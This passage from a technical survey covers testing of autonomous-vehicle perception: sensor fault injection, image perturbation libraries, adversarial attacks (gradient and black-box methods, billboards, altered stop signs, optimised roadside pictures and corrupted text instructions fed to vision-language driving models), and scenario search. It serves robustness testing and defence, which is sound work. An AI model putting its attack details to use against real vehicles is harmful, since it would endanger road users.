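Lidar has faults that no camera filter can represent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 routines for injecting faults into recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. An ageing laser shortens the lidar's range, a failing detector adds points where there is nothing, and dirt on the window leaves a blind patch. Other lidars nearby can add structured noise.

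In fog a laser pulse loses strength on the way out and on the way back, so the routine multiplies the intensity of a return from distance $r$ by $e^{-2\beta r}$. At half the visibility distance $V$, 2% of the intensity is left. The routine also discards every return from beyond $V$. The team uses this as a scale of severity and doesn't claim that it predicts a lidar's range in fog.

Mounting errors are harder to notice because the data look normal. If a lidar is rotated by two degrees, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead appears about 1.4 metres to one side of her true position, which could place her on the pavement when she is in the road. Timing errors are also hard to notice. The toolkit can deliver data one, two, four or eight images late, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten images per second. At 30 km/h, a car travels 6.7 metres in 0.8 seconds.

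The toolkit keeps permanent damage, such as a cracked lens, the same for as long as the fault lasts, and generates transient faults anew for each image. It can also combine the two, so that condensation varies around a fixed crack. Possenti and colleagues set most of the four severity levels by judgement and have not calibrated any of them against damaged sensors. They therefore describe the toolkit's results as "sensitivity evidence" and warn against reading them as safety figures.

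### Changing what the planner receives

Engineers call a model that corrupts the object list directly a perception error model. In the notation of *CoPEM* (2022), it takes the true world $W$, which the simulator knows exactly, and returns a perceived world

$$\tilde{W} = W + \mathcal{E},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the perception error. One part of the model decides whether the system detects each object at all, and another draws errors in properties such as its position. Both can depend on conditions such as weather.

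Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, used this approach at a simulated junction where the ego vehicle had to find a gap between five crossing vehicles. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected faults and 9,661 with them. Without the faults, the odds of a collision were about one in a hundred. The faults multiplied those odds as follows:

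| Fault in the object list | Collision odds, relative to no fault |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 |
| A whole sector of the view is blind | 4.9 |
| All positions are rotated | 2.5 |
| A vehicle that doesn't exist appears | 2.2 |
| The information arrives late | 1.8 |
| Distances to the junction are wrong | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The ranking is specific to this junction. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while no leftward rotation had a significant effect, probably because all the traffic came from the left. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

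The study also reports that faults cut the average minimum distance to other vehicles from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, but that figure is suspect. For permanent faults, the software decided at random at the start of each run whether the fault would occur, using one of five probabilities between 1% and 50%. With roughly equal numbers of runs at each probability, only about 18% of the runs had a fault. Yet the average distance across all the permanent-fault runs fell by 1.73 metres. For that to happen, each affected run would have had to lose about 9.5 metres, more than the 8.62-metre average without faults. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds are more believable because they rose with the probability of a fault, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

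The value of such tests depends on whether the injected errors resemble those of a real detector. A real detector loses distant and half-hidden people more often than near ones, whereas Nascimento's team chose the missing car in advance. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model to imitate modern detectors' mistakes, and its realistic errors raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. By contrast, in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) use a simulator that has no perception system. They translate the labels "fog", "rain" and "night" into errors in position, speed and lane offset, which they call a proxy. Whatever the label, a failure in these tests is evidence only about how well the driving logic tolerates wrong numbers.

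### PerturbationDrive

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026; March 2026 version) describes the most extensive of these tools for finished camera images, a free library. In closed-loop tests, the library alters each image from the simulator before passing it to the driving system. It can also process a folder of stored images for component-level tests.

Its 38 static perturbations treat each image separately and fall into eight groups:

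| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, random black and white pixels, JPEG artefacts |
| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion blur, zoom blur |
| Weather and light | Fog, snow, frosted glass, brightness, contrast |
| Distortion | Elastic warping, large pixels, blended regions |
| Geometry | Shifting, scaling, rotation, reflection |
| Drawn patterns | Splatter, dotted lines, black rectangles |
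| Colour and tone | Swapped colour channels, greyscale, saturation |
| Generative | A neural network repaints the whole image in another style |

Some of these transformations correspond to recognisable camera faults. Others, such as zigzag lines across the road, have no obvious physical cause and test whether the network relies on fragile details. The team's default set excludes any transformation that makes the scene nonsensical, such as turning it upside down.

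Dynamic perturbations continue from one image to the next. Some come from video clips of rain, snow, smoke or birds filmed against a green screen. The software makes the green background transparent and lays the frames over the camera view in order. Others simulate drops and flakes on the lens as particles, each with a position, size and velocity that the software updates for every image. These particles drift across the view without flickering, which addresses the independence problem described above, but they don't make the road look wet or darken the sky.

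A third kind targets the pixels that influence the network most. The software computes a sensitivity map, by default with a method called Grad-CAM, and turns it into a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1. If $p(x)$ is the perturbed version of image $x$, the network receives

$$x' = m \odot p(x) + (1 - m) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask can select the most influential pixels, the least influential ones, or the same number at random. The random version is a useful control: if blurring the "important" tenth of the image does no more harm than blurring a random tenth, the map has not found what the network depends on. Even a targeted blur is seldom the most damaging change of its size, which takes optimisation to find. The library can also search over perturbations and road shapes together.

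### What the five intensities mean

Every perturbation has five intensities. For the static ones, three assessors independently watched the effect grow until they could no longer confidently tell from the image how to drive. The team set the maximum just below the point the assessors agreed on and divided the range into five equal steps.

If testers use only images that a person could still drive from, a network that fails on them has fallen short of a human standard. This limit also keeps testers from counting it as a failure when a network cannot drive from a completely black image.

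Legibility is a poor measure of physical realism. People can read a street scene with its red and blue channels swapped, though no ordinary road looks like that, while low sun on a dirty windscreen can make a real road unreadable. Calibrating by legibility keeps the colour swap and excludes the glare, even though a car may meet that glare on a winter afternoon and must slow down safely. The severity scale also has no physical units. Level 3 fog isn't defined by visibility in metres, or level 3 noise by a photon count, so an engineer can't look up how often either occurs within the operational design domain. Equal steps in a filter's setting aren't equal steps in difficulty, and level 3 of one perturbation may differ in severity from level 3 of another.

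The scale for dynamic perturbations changes only their opacity, from 20% to 100%. A lighter simulated snowstorm therefore has the same flakes in the same places, but fainter, whereas real light snow has fewer flakes.

Some faults can be calibrated to physical quantities. Photon counts can set the noise level, and visibility can set the fog density if the simulator supplies the distance to each pixel. Until someone does this, the five levels are good for comparing two versions of the same network under the same perturbation, but not for estimating how likely the car is to fail in real weather.

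### The 2025 benchmark

The same three researchers, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, had already used an earlier version of the library for a large comparison, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025). They collected 38 perturbations from the literature, stopping when ten papers in a row added nothing new. They then dropped five that produced invalid or unrealistic driving images: shearing, rotation, reflection and the two generative methods.

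Another perturbation, zoom blur, was eliminated because it was too slow. The faster of the two simulators produces 30 images per second, so a perturbation has 33.3 milliseconds to finish before the next image arrives. If it takes longer, the car may leave the road because its commands came late, and the failure will be wrongly attributed to the driving network. Most perturbations took less than 10 milliseconds on an Apple M1 processor, but zoom blur took 95.6. Removing it left 32 perturbations. The limit ignores the time that the driving network itself needs, so the real margin is smaller.

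The team tested a segmentation network, SegFormer, and an end-to-end driving network, DAVE-2. SegFormer labelled stored images from Virtual KITTI, a synthetic driving dataset. The team scored its labels by intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. DAVE-2 had to keep a simulated car in its lane by converting each camera image into steering and throttle commands. The team tested each perturbation at five intensities on ten roads, giving 50 runs in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Without perturbations, every run succeeded.

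| Perturbation | Segmentation overlap | Driving success, Udacity | Driving success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |

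Snow caused 35 failures in Udacity and two in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the cars' physics explains most such differences, since Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly according to the commands. Physics may contribute, but the team also trained a separate DAVE-2 network in each simulator, on different images, so the difference could also come from the scenery, the training data or the network. Changes in contrast and saturation did more damage in Donkey Car, so Udacity is not simply the harder simulator to drive in. To isolate the cause, someone would have to change one factor at a time, for example by testing the same network in the same scenery with two different physics models of the car.

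The table can't show how a segmentation error affects a vehicle, because SegFormer was not steering the car and the two columns describe different networks tested on different images. Random pixels cut the overlap by 38% and hardly affected the driving, while snow did the reverse in Udacity, but this doesn't establish that segmentation scores fail to predict driving. Testing that would take a modular system whose planner uses the segmentation, with both scores recorded in the same run.

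Averages over five intensities also hide how early performance starts to fall. With Gaussian noise, the overlap averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.64 at the mildest intensity to 0.23 at the strongest. The timings need more caution than the success counts, because the published averages for successful Udacity runs with scaled and shifted images are 221 and 324 seconds, above the 200-second limit.

### Retraining on perturbed images

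Lambertenghi and colleagues then tested whether training on these artificial faults would help in weather rendered by the simulator. They trained SegFormer for one more pass on images with every perturbation at maximum intensity. Its overlap rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog, from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain and from 0.663 to 0.718 in clear conditions.

For DAVE-2 they used two new roads in Udacity. The network drove under perturbations while a conventional controller, which knew the course of the road, recorded the correct steering and throttle at each moment. After one pass of training on those recordings, the network drove a separate set of test roads, some of them deliberately unlike the ones it had learned on:

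| Rendered conditions | Success before (failed roads) | Success after (failed roads) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% (5) | 78% (3) |
| Fog | 14% (12) | 57% (6) |
| Rain | 42% (8) | 78% (3) |
| Snow | 35% (9) | 78% (3) |
| Dawn | 57% (6) | 64% (5) |
| Moonlight | 21% (11) | 78% (3) |
| Starlight | 21% (11) | 78% (3) |
| Dark and overcast | 5% (7) | 85% (2) |

The 5% in the last row is probably a misprint for 50%. The team describes 15 test roads, but the other percentages fit 14, since two successes out of 14 make 14% and eight make 57%. On 14 roads, seven failures mean 50% success. If so, the improvement in the dark was from 50% to 85%, much smaller than the 80-point gain that the team highlights.

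The gains in fog, snow and rain are still large for so little extra training, but it is less certain how much of them came from the perturbations. Both networks also saw new scenes or roads during the extra training, and both improved in clear weather, where resistance to image faults shouldn't matter much. A control network trained for the same time on clean images of the same new roads would separate the two effects, but the team reports none. The perturbations also included artificial fog and snow, so the rendered weather was not entirely new to the networks. The improvement at night and in rain is therefore better evidence that the training carried over to other conditions.

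The car drove less smoothly after retraining. The team measured jitter, the rate at which the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the width of the lane. In clear weather, average jitter rose from 2.32% to 5.20% on the roads that the car completed. Some of that rise may come from the harder roads that only the retrained network could finish, because the two averages cover different sets of roads.

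## Adversarial examples

Fog, blur and sensor noise each have a fixed form, and the tester varies only their strength. For an adversarial example, the tester uses an optimiser to find the form as well. The resulting change can cause errors in a network that tolerates random noise of the same size. Many studies of these attacks never tested whether the change could also make a car break a traffic rule or crash.

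### Chosen changes and random ones

As in the pedestrian example, the optimiser looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that maximises the model's error $L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$. The usual limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the $\infty$ means that $\varepsilon$ applies separately to each colour value of each pixel. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255. A common limit is 8, about 3% of that range, and a change this small is hard to see.

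A linear model shows why the choice of change matters so much. Suppose a detector's score is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ over $n$ inputs, where each weight is either $w$ or $-w$, with $w > 0$. To lower the score, the optimiser subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by $w\varepsilon$, for a total of $nw\varepsilon$. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel, and the total effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,w\varepsilon$. The effect of the chosen change is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as that of a typical random one. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388.

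For example, if colour values run from 0 to 1, with $w = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chosen change lowers the score by 1.5, while a typical random change moves it by 0.004. A random change reaches 1% of the chosen change's effect about once in 19,000 tries, and 2% less than once in 200 trillion. A detector could therefore pass a noise test on a million images even if every one of them had an adversarial example nearby. Finding an adversarial example also gives almost no information about how often ordinary noise will cause a failure.

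The figure of 388 is only an illustration, because real networks are not linear and their weights differ in size. With unequal weights the ratio becomes $\sum_i |w_i| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is never more than $\sqrt{n}$. If only 1% of the inputs affected the score, all equally, the ratio would be about 39.

Close to any one image, though, a network behaves roughly like the linear model, with the gradient of its error in place of the weights. The one-step method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced as the fast gradient sign method, applies the same reasoning:

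$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

It needs only one gradient calculation, but the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step may miss the most harmful point. The iterated method, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k),y)\big)\Big).$$

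Clipping brings any value beyond the limit back within it. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 steps of 2 within a limit of 8 on the 255-point scale, which takes one or two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

Neither method is sure to find the worst change. A successful search proves that a harmful change exists, but a search may fail only because the optimiser was too weak or had the wrong objective. Bouzidi's team compared several objectives under the same limit. Maximising the planning model's training error did less damage than optimising for dangerous paths, such as ones that drift off the road. A tester who maximises training error can therefore overestimate how safe a system is.

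### Testing without the network's gradients

The gradient methods need white-box access, meaning that the tester has the network's weights. With black-box access, the tester can only submit images and read the outputs. It is still possible to estimate the gradient by trying random changes $u_i$ and their opposites:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(x+\sigma u_i)-J(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

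$J$ is the score that the tester wants to raise, and $\sigma$ is the size of each trial change. If a change raises the score and its opposite lowers it, the estimate moves in the direction of the change that raised it. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, used 20 random directions and their opposites in each of 150 rounds, or 6,000 trials in all. Measuring the effect of each red, green and blue value in a 224 × 224 image separately would take over 150,000 trials for a single gradient. The estimate is much rougher than a true gradient, so a failed search is weaker evidence of robustness than one that uses the true gradient.

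A tester who cannot query the target network thousands of times, for example because it runs in a production car, can optimise an adversarial example against a different network and check whether it also fools the target. It often does, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. If it doesn't, the target may still be vulnerable to another example.

### From one image to a moving car

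An altered image is not yet a hazard on the road. The car's camera delivers a new image many times a second, and a printed pattern looks different in each one as the car approaches. The standard remedy is to optimise the average error over a range of viewing conditions,

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L\big(f(t(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where each $t$ is a random combination of shift, rotation, size and brightness. This is known as expectation over transformation. The result is only as good as the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. Suppose a sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres and 120 pixels wide at 10 metres. A car driving at constant speed between those distances spends two-thirds of the time beyond 20 metres, where the sign is less than 60 pixels wide. If a tester samples all widths equally, only a third of the samples fall in that range, and the resulting average describes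 a drive that never happens.

In *DeepBillboard* (2020), Zhou, Li and colleagues searched for a single billboard picture that would shift a network's steering angle in as many images as possible from a whole drive past the billboard. Their scores included the average shift and the share of images in which the shift exceeded a threshold. Across seven recorded scenes and four steering networks, the average shift reached 41.93 degrees. They then printed billboards and filmed them from a human-driven car passing at 20 mph. A network's average shift on this footage ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees, depending on the weather and the intended direction, and the shift exceeded the 19.8-degree threshold in 268 of 900 images.

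Zhou and colleagues chose that threshold because a car heading 19.8 degrees off course at 20 mph moves one metre sideways in a third of a second. But turning the wheels doesn't change a car's heading at once. A car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and its front wheels turned by 19.8 degrees would drift about 0.6 metres in that time. If the angle is the steering wheel's, as in one of the datasets they used, the drift is a few centimetres. The threshold therefore overstates the danger of the errors.

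The larger problem is that the test was open-loop. The driver kept the car straight regardless of the network's output, so the camera always filmed the billboard from roughly the positions covered by the optimiser's images. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) explains why the effect fades once the network steers. The car can turn its wheels only so fast, and the next image soon replaces the one that caused the error. If the billboard does push the car off course, it becomes less effective because the car reaches positions from which the optimiser had no images.

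DeepManeuver therefore alternates between optimisation and simulation. After each step of the simulated drive, it updates the billboard image $\eta$ by minimising

$$L_1\big(N(x_n+\eta),\,\psi^*_n\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} L_2\big(N(x_t+\eta),\,\psi_t\big),$$

where $N$ is the steering network, $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$ and $x_t + \eta$ is that image with the billboard in it. The first term pulls the steering towards the target angle $\psi^*_n$. The second keeps the earlier steering angles $\psi_t$ as they were, because without them the car would not have reached its present position.

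To compare the methods, von Stein and colleagues trained a DAVE-2 network, the end-to-end design in the 2025 perturbation benchmark, to drive in the BeamNG simulator. They tested left and right turns on three road shapes, with three levels of detail in the billboard image. For each combination, they generated 50 billboards per method to make the car leave the road or crash, and drove past each one ten times. DeepManeuver succeeded in 47% of the runs on average and their version of DeepBillboard in 26%, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. DeepBillboard reached 38% when they added two of DeepManeuver's other features, random noise during optimisation and a second recording of the approach, so adapting to the car's movement explains less than half of the difference.

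Results varied much more between road situations than between methods. On a straight road, all three methods forced the car off to the right in at least 88% of runs. To the left, DeepBillboard caused three crashes in 1,500 runs, and DeepManeuver succeeded in 21% to 30% of runs. The training images contained more right turns than left, and von Stein and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to them. If so, the test revealed a flaw in the training data that would matter even without an adversarial billboard. However, they had trained a simple network to drive a single track, and they expect the methods to work less well on better networks.

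### Stop signs: misses that didn't matter

A modular system has more ways to recover from a detection error, because a tracker and a planner process the detector's output before the car brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much difference this makes. They took published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors and printed the signs at full size. They placed each sign beside a road and filmed it along the driving direction to get a detection rate for each of nine distance bands, from 45 down to 4 metres. In a simulator, they deleted detections of a virtual stop sign to match those rates and let a tracker, a planner and a controller drive the car.

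The most successful attack made the YOLOv2 detector miss the sign in an average of 71.2% of images across the nine bands. The other four combinations of attack and detector had success rates between 5.2% and 53.3%. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The detection rates by distance explain much of this:

| Distance to sign | YOLOv2, normal sign | YOLOv2, altered sign | YOLOv5, normal sign | YOLOv5, altered sign |
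|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLOv2 couldn't detect even the normal sign beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, the normal sign was "hidden" in 66.4% of images, so the attack added less than five percentage points to the miss rate. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one. The attack had a clearer effect on YOLOv5, raising the average miss rate from 26.0% to 41.0%, but nearly all of the extra misses were beyond 20 metres.

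Whether those misses matter depends on the braking distance, which is $v^2/2a$ for a car at speed $v$ decelerating at rate $a$. At 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. Misses closer than this come too late to affect whether the car can stop, and those far beyond it do no harm if the detector finds the sign before the car has to brake. YOLOv5 still found the altered sign in 88.2% of images at distances between 20 and 25 metres.

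The tracker then compensates for missed detections. It starts tracking an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after a longer run of misses, which is 40 in one of the study's settings. At 20 images per second and 35 mph, the car travels 31 metres during 40 misses. To make the tracker drop a sign by the braking point at 20 metres, an attack would have to hide the sign continuously from 51 metres onwards, where these one-stage detectors could not yet detect it anyway. In practice, the attack therefore has to prevent the tracker from ever starting to track the sign.

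Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system, accounting for how long the car spends at each distance and concentrating on the range in which misses affect braking. For YOLOv5, the average over all distances rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, and the average within the critical range rose from 26.6% to 57.4%. Across three detectors, the car ran the stop sign in 43 of 60 runs, compared with none with the original attacks. The comparison covers only speeds at which the car always stopped for a normal sign.

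The original result therefore showed that those attacks had aimed at the wrong thing, not that the driving system was robust. It was also specific to stop signs and strong braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. In the pedestrian tests, collisions occurred in 47% of runs with a published T-shirt pattern before the redesign and 82% afterwards. The study reports no runs with an ordinary shirt, so some of those collisions may have had nothing to do with the pattern.

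The simulation also decided separately for each image whether to delete the detection. Real misses tend to cluster, as with water drops on a lens, because successive images show the same sign in the same light. Clustering would make a run of misses more likely to last longer than the tracker can bridge, so the zero in the first experiment is probably a little too low.

### Four commercial cars

Wang's group at the University of California, Irvine, next tried the published attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). Two of the models recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both), which gives five functions to test. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the attacks against two public detectors and relied on them transferring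 to the cars. Three attack methods, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

Of the 30 attack cases tested, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Faulty copies of the attacks probably don't explain the difference, since the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on research models.

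With only three runs per combination, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The result for the whole set is more certain because the failures were consistent. The tests also checked only whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so they don't show how the two successful attacks would have affected the car's driving.

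Wang and colleagues found that some of the failures probably occur because certain cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position. A tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing it. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still behaved as if the sign were there.

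### How sign memory changes the odds

Suppose the approach to a sign consists of $n$ moments, each long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack succeeds at any one moment. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. To make the car register a fake sign, it has to succeed only once:

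$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and faking in 96.9%. An average over images would give 50% for both.

Both formulas assume that outcomes at different moments are independent, which is doubtful when the sign, the light and the network stay the same. If the outcomes always matched, both probabilities would be $p$. Real outcomes are probably partly correlated, so the formulas tend to exaggerate the difference between the two probabilities.

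When the team applied a version of this calculation to attacks with full access to the detector, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one hiding method and from 87.1% to 45.1% for another. Judged by single images, the second method was better at hiding signs than at faking them, but with memory it hid a sign in 45.1% of approaches and faked one in 87.6%. A defence therefore has to work at every moment to stop fake signs but only once to stop hiding.

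The calculation also shows that the road tests were biased against the attacks. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, so 50 metres took about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. If an attack succeeds in 90% of one-second intervals, it hides the sign throughout $0.9^4 = 66\%$ of approaches at 30 mph but only $0.9^{22} = 10\%$ at 5 mph. Some attacks that failed in the tests on a car park roof might succeed more often at normal speed.

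But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. That car's stop-sign detector must have missed the altered signs throughout the slow approach. The cars' networks evidently differ a good deal, for reasons an outsider can't determine.

### Newer driving models

Recent research has moved on to end-to-end models, which have no separate detector to attack. In 2026, Bouzidi and colleagues tested four planners that use camera images to score each path in a fixed list, then follow the path with the highest score. If a safe path scores 0.51 and a dangerous one 0.50, a tiny shift in the scores is enough to make the planner choose the dangerous path. The team changed pixel values in only the front camera's image, by at most 8 on the 255-point scale, and raised the collision rate to between 25.8%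 and 50.7%, depending on the planner.

Those figures describe single decisions. The benchmark, NAVSIM, follows one planned path through a recorded scene for a few seconds and provides no new camera images, so the planner cannot correct itself. An attacker would also need the network's weights and control of the live camera feed. None of the four planners has a separate check that rejects a path leading into another vehicle, which Bouzidi and colleagues regard as the central weakness. A production car with such a check might avoid many of these collisions.

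In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, as they drove a busy 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. The attacks added blur, coloured stripes and false objects to the camera images and left the other sensors untouched. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that covers 90% of the route and hits one vehicle scores 54, while a car that stops for good after ten metres scores about 1. A 99% fall may therefore mean that the car got stuck rather than crashed. The blur and stripes were predefined, so they are closer to the perturbations in PerturbationDrive than to optimised attacks.

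Fernandez's team tested three vision-language models that recommend an action in words. With an optimised picture beside the road, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of images, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. Like the 71.2% for stop signs, these figures are shares of images and don't measure how often simulated cars crashed. But the comparison with normal images shows that the picture caused the errors. The errors lasted for six to eight consecutive images, sampled every half second. A tracker that bridges isolated misses would help little against a wrong recommendation that lasts three seconds.

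These models can also fail when their language input is corrupted. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the text instructions to NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, using misspellings, scrambled words and odd capital letters. In closed-loop simulation, up to 72% of runs counted as successful attacks, meaning that the car strayed further from the reference path than it did with clean text, by more than a set threshold and for a minimum time. Such a deviation can be harmless, and the team recorded collisions separately. The corruptions in the closed-loop runs were random, not optimised, so ordinary speech recognition errors could plausibly have similar effects.

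### Are such tests realistic?

Ordinary noise will practically never produce an optimised pattern, so adversarial failures can't be used to estimate the crash rate of a car that nobody is attacking. Many attacks also assume the attacker has the network's weights, and most of the attacks that Wang's group tried on commercial cars had no effect. Even so, 73.68% of practitioners in a survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) stressed adversarial attacks as a concern, although the percentages suggest that only about 19 people answered.

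The objection is sound when a developer uses these tests to estimate everyday risk, but it is weaker when the goal is to find faults, because the optimiser finds failures that random testing would miss. Two attacks worked every time on a car from a popular brand. The redesigned stop-sign attacks also show that a failed attack gives a developer little reassurance, since the same detectors and driving software let the car run the sign once the attack had a better objective.

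Testers should give little weight to an attack's success rate on images until they have compared it with the result for an unaltered object and repeated the test with the whole system driving. Failures confirmed by both checks are worth fixing, even if the exact pattern will never appear on a road.

The usual repair is adversarial training, which fits the network's weights $\theta$ to the worst images that the optimiser can find:

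$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training with 20 gradient steps per image takes roughly 20 times as much computation per pass as ordinary training. Practitioners in the survey complained about the computation and about added delay in the running system. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network hardened against faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a conspicuous patch. Some failures suggest an easier fix. The DAVE-2 network was very easy to push off the road to the right, so the obvious first step is to record more left-hand bends for its training data.

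## Searching for scenarios that make the vehicle fail

Besides altering the image with an adversarial example, a tester can change the scene, for instance by moving the place where the pedestrian steps out, and look for the settings at which the car hits her. Choosing those settings at random wastes most of the simulations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, illustrate this with a car that joins a main road while another car approaches on it. Suppose both cars hold the same constant speed and collide only if they are within 5 metres of the merging point at the same moment. If their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, the test passes even if the joining car has detected nothing. When both distances are chosen at random between 0 and 100 metres, they differ by more than 10 metres in 81% of the tests.

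Directed test generation runs a scenario, scores it, and uses the scores so far to choose the next one. It repeats this until the car fails or the simulation budget runs out. A plain pass or fail is of little use as a score because it doesn't show which of two passing runs came closer to failure.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Tuncali's team wrote their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "always" ($\square$) and "eventually" ($\lozenge$), which can carry time limits. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest road user, "always keep at least 2 metres away" becomes $\square\,(d \ge 2)$. The margin at any moment is $d - 2$, and the robustness value of the whole run is the smallest margin:

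$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(d(t) - 2\big).$$

If the simulator records distances of 9, 5, 2.4 and 3 metres, the margins are 7, 3, 0.4 and 1, and the run scores 0.4. Distances of 9, 5 and 1.5 metres give a score of −0.5. The score also measures how much the distances in a run could change without changing the verdict. The car in the first run still passes if every distance changes by less than 0.4 metres.

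Longer requirements get their scores from their parts:

| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| always A | The smallest value of A during the run |
| eventually A | The largest value of A during the run |

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of the scores for "not A" and "B". In the 2018 jaywalking tests, the requirement forbade collisions only while the ego vehicle was moving, defined as exceeding a small threshold speed. If the car touches someone at 0.3 metres per second above the threshold, "not moving" scores −0.3, so the requirement's score can't be lower than that. Slow contacts therefore score close to zero. This scoring has a weakness, because it compares speeds with distances and so depends on the units used. With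 speeds in kilometres per hour, the same contact could score as low as −1.1.

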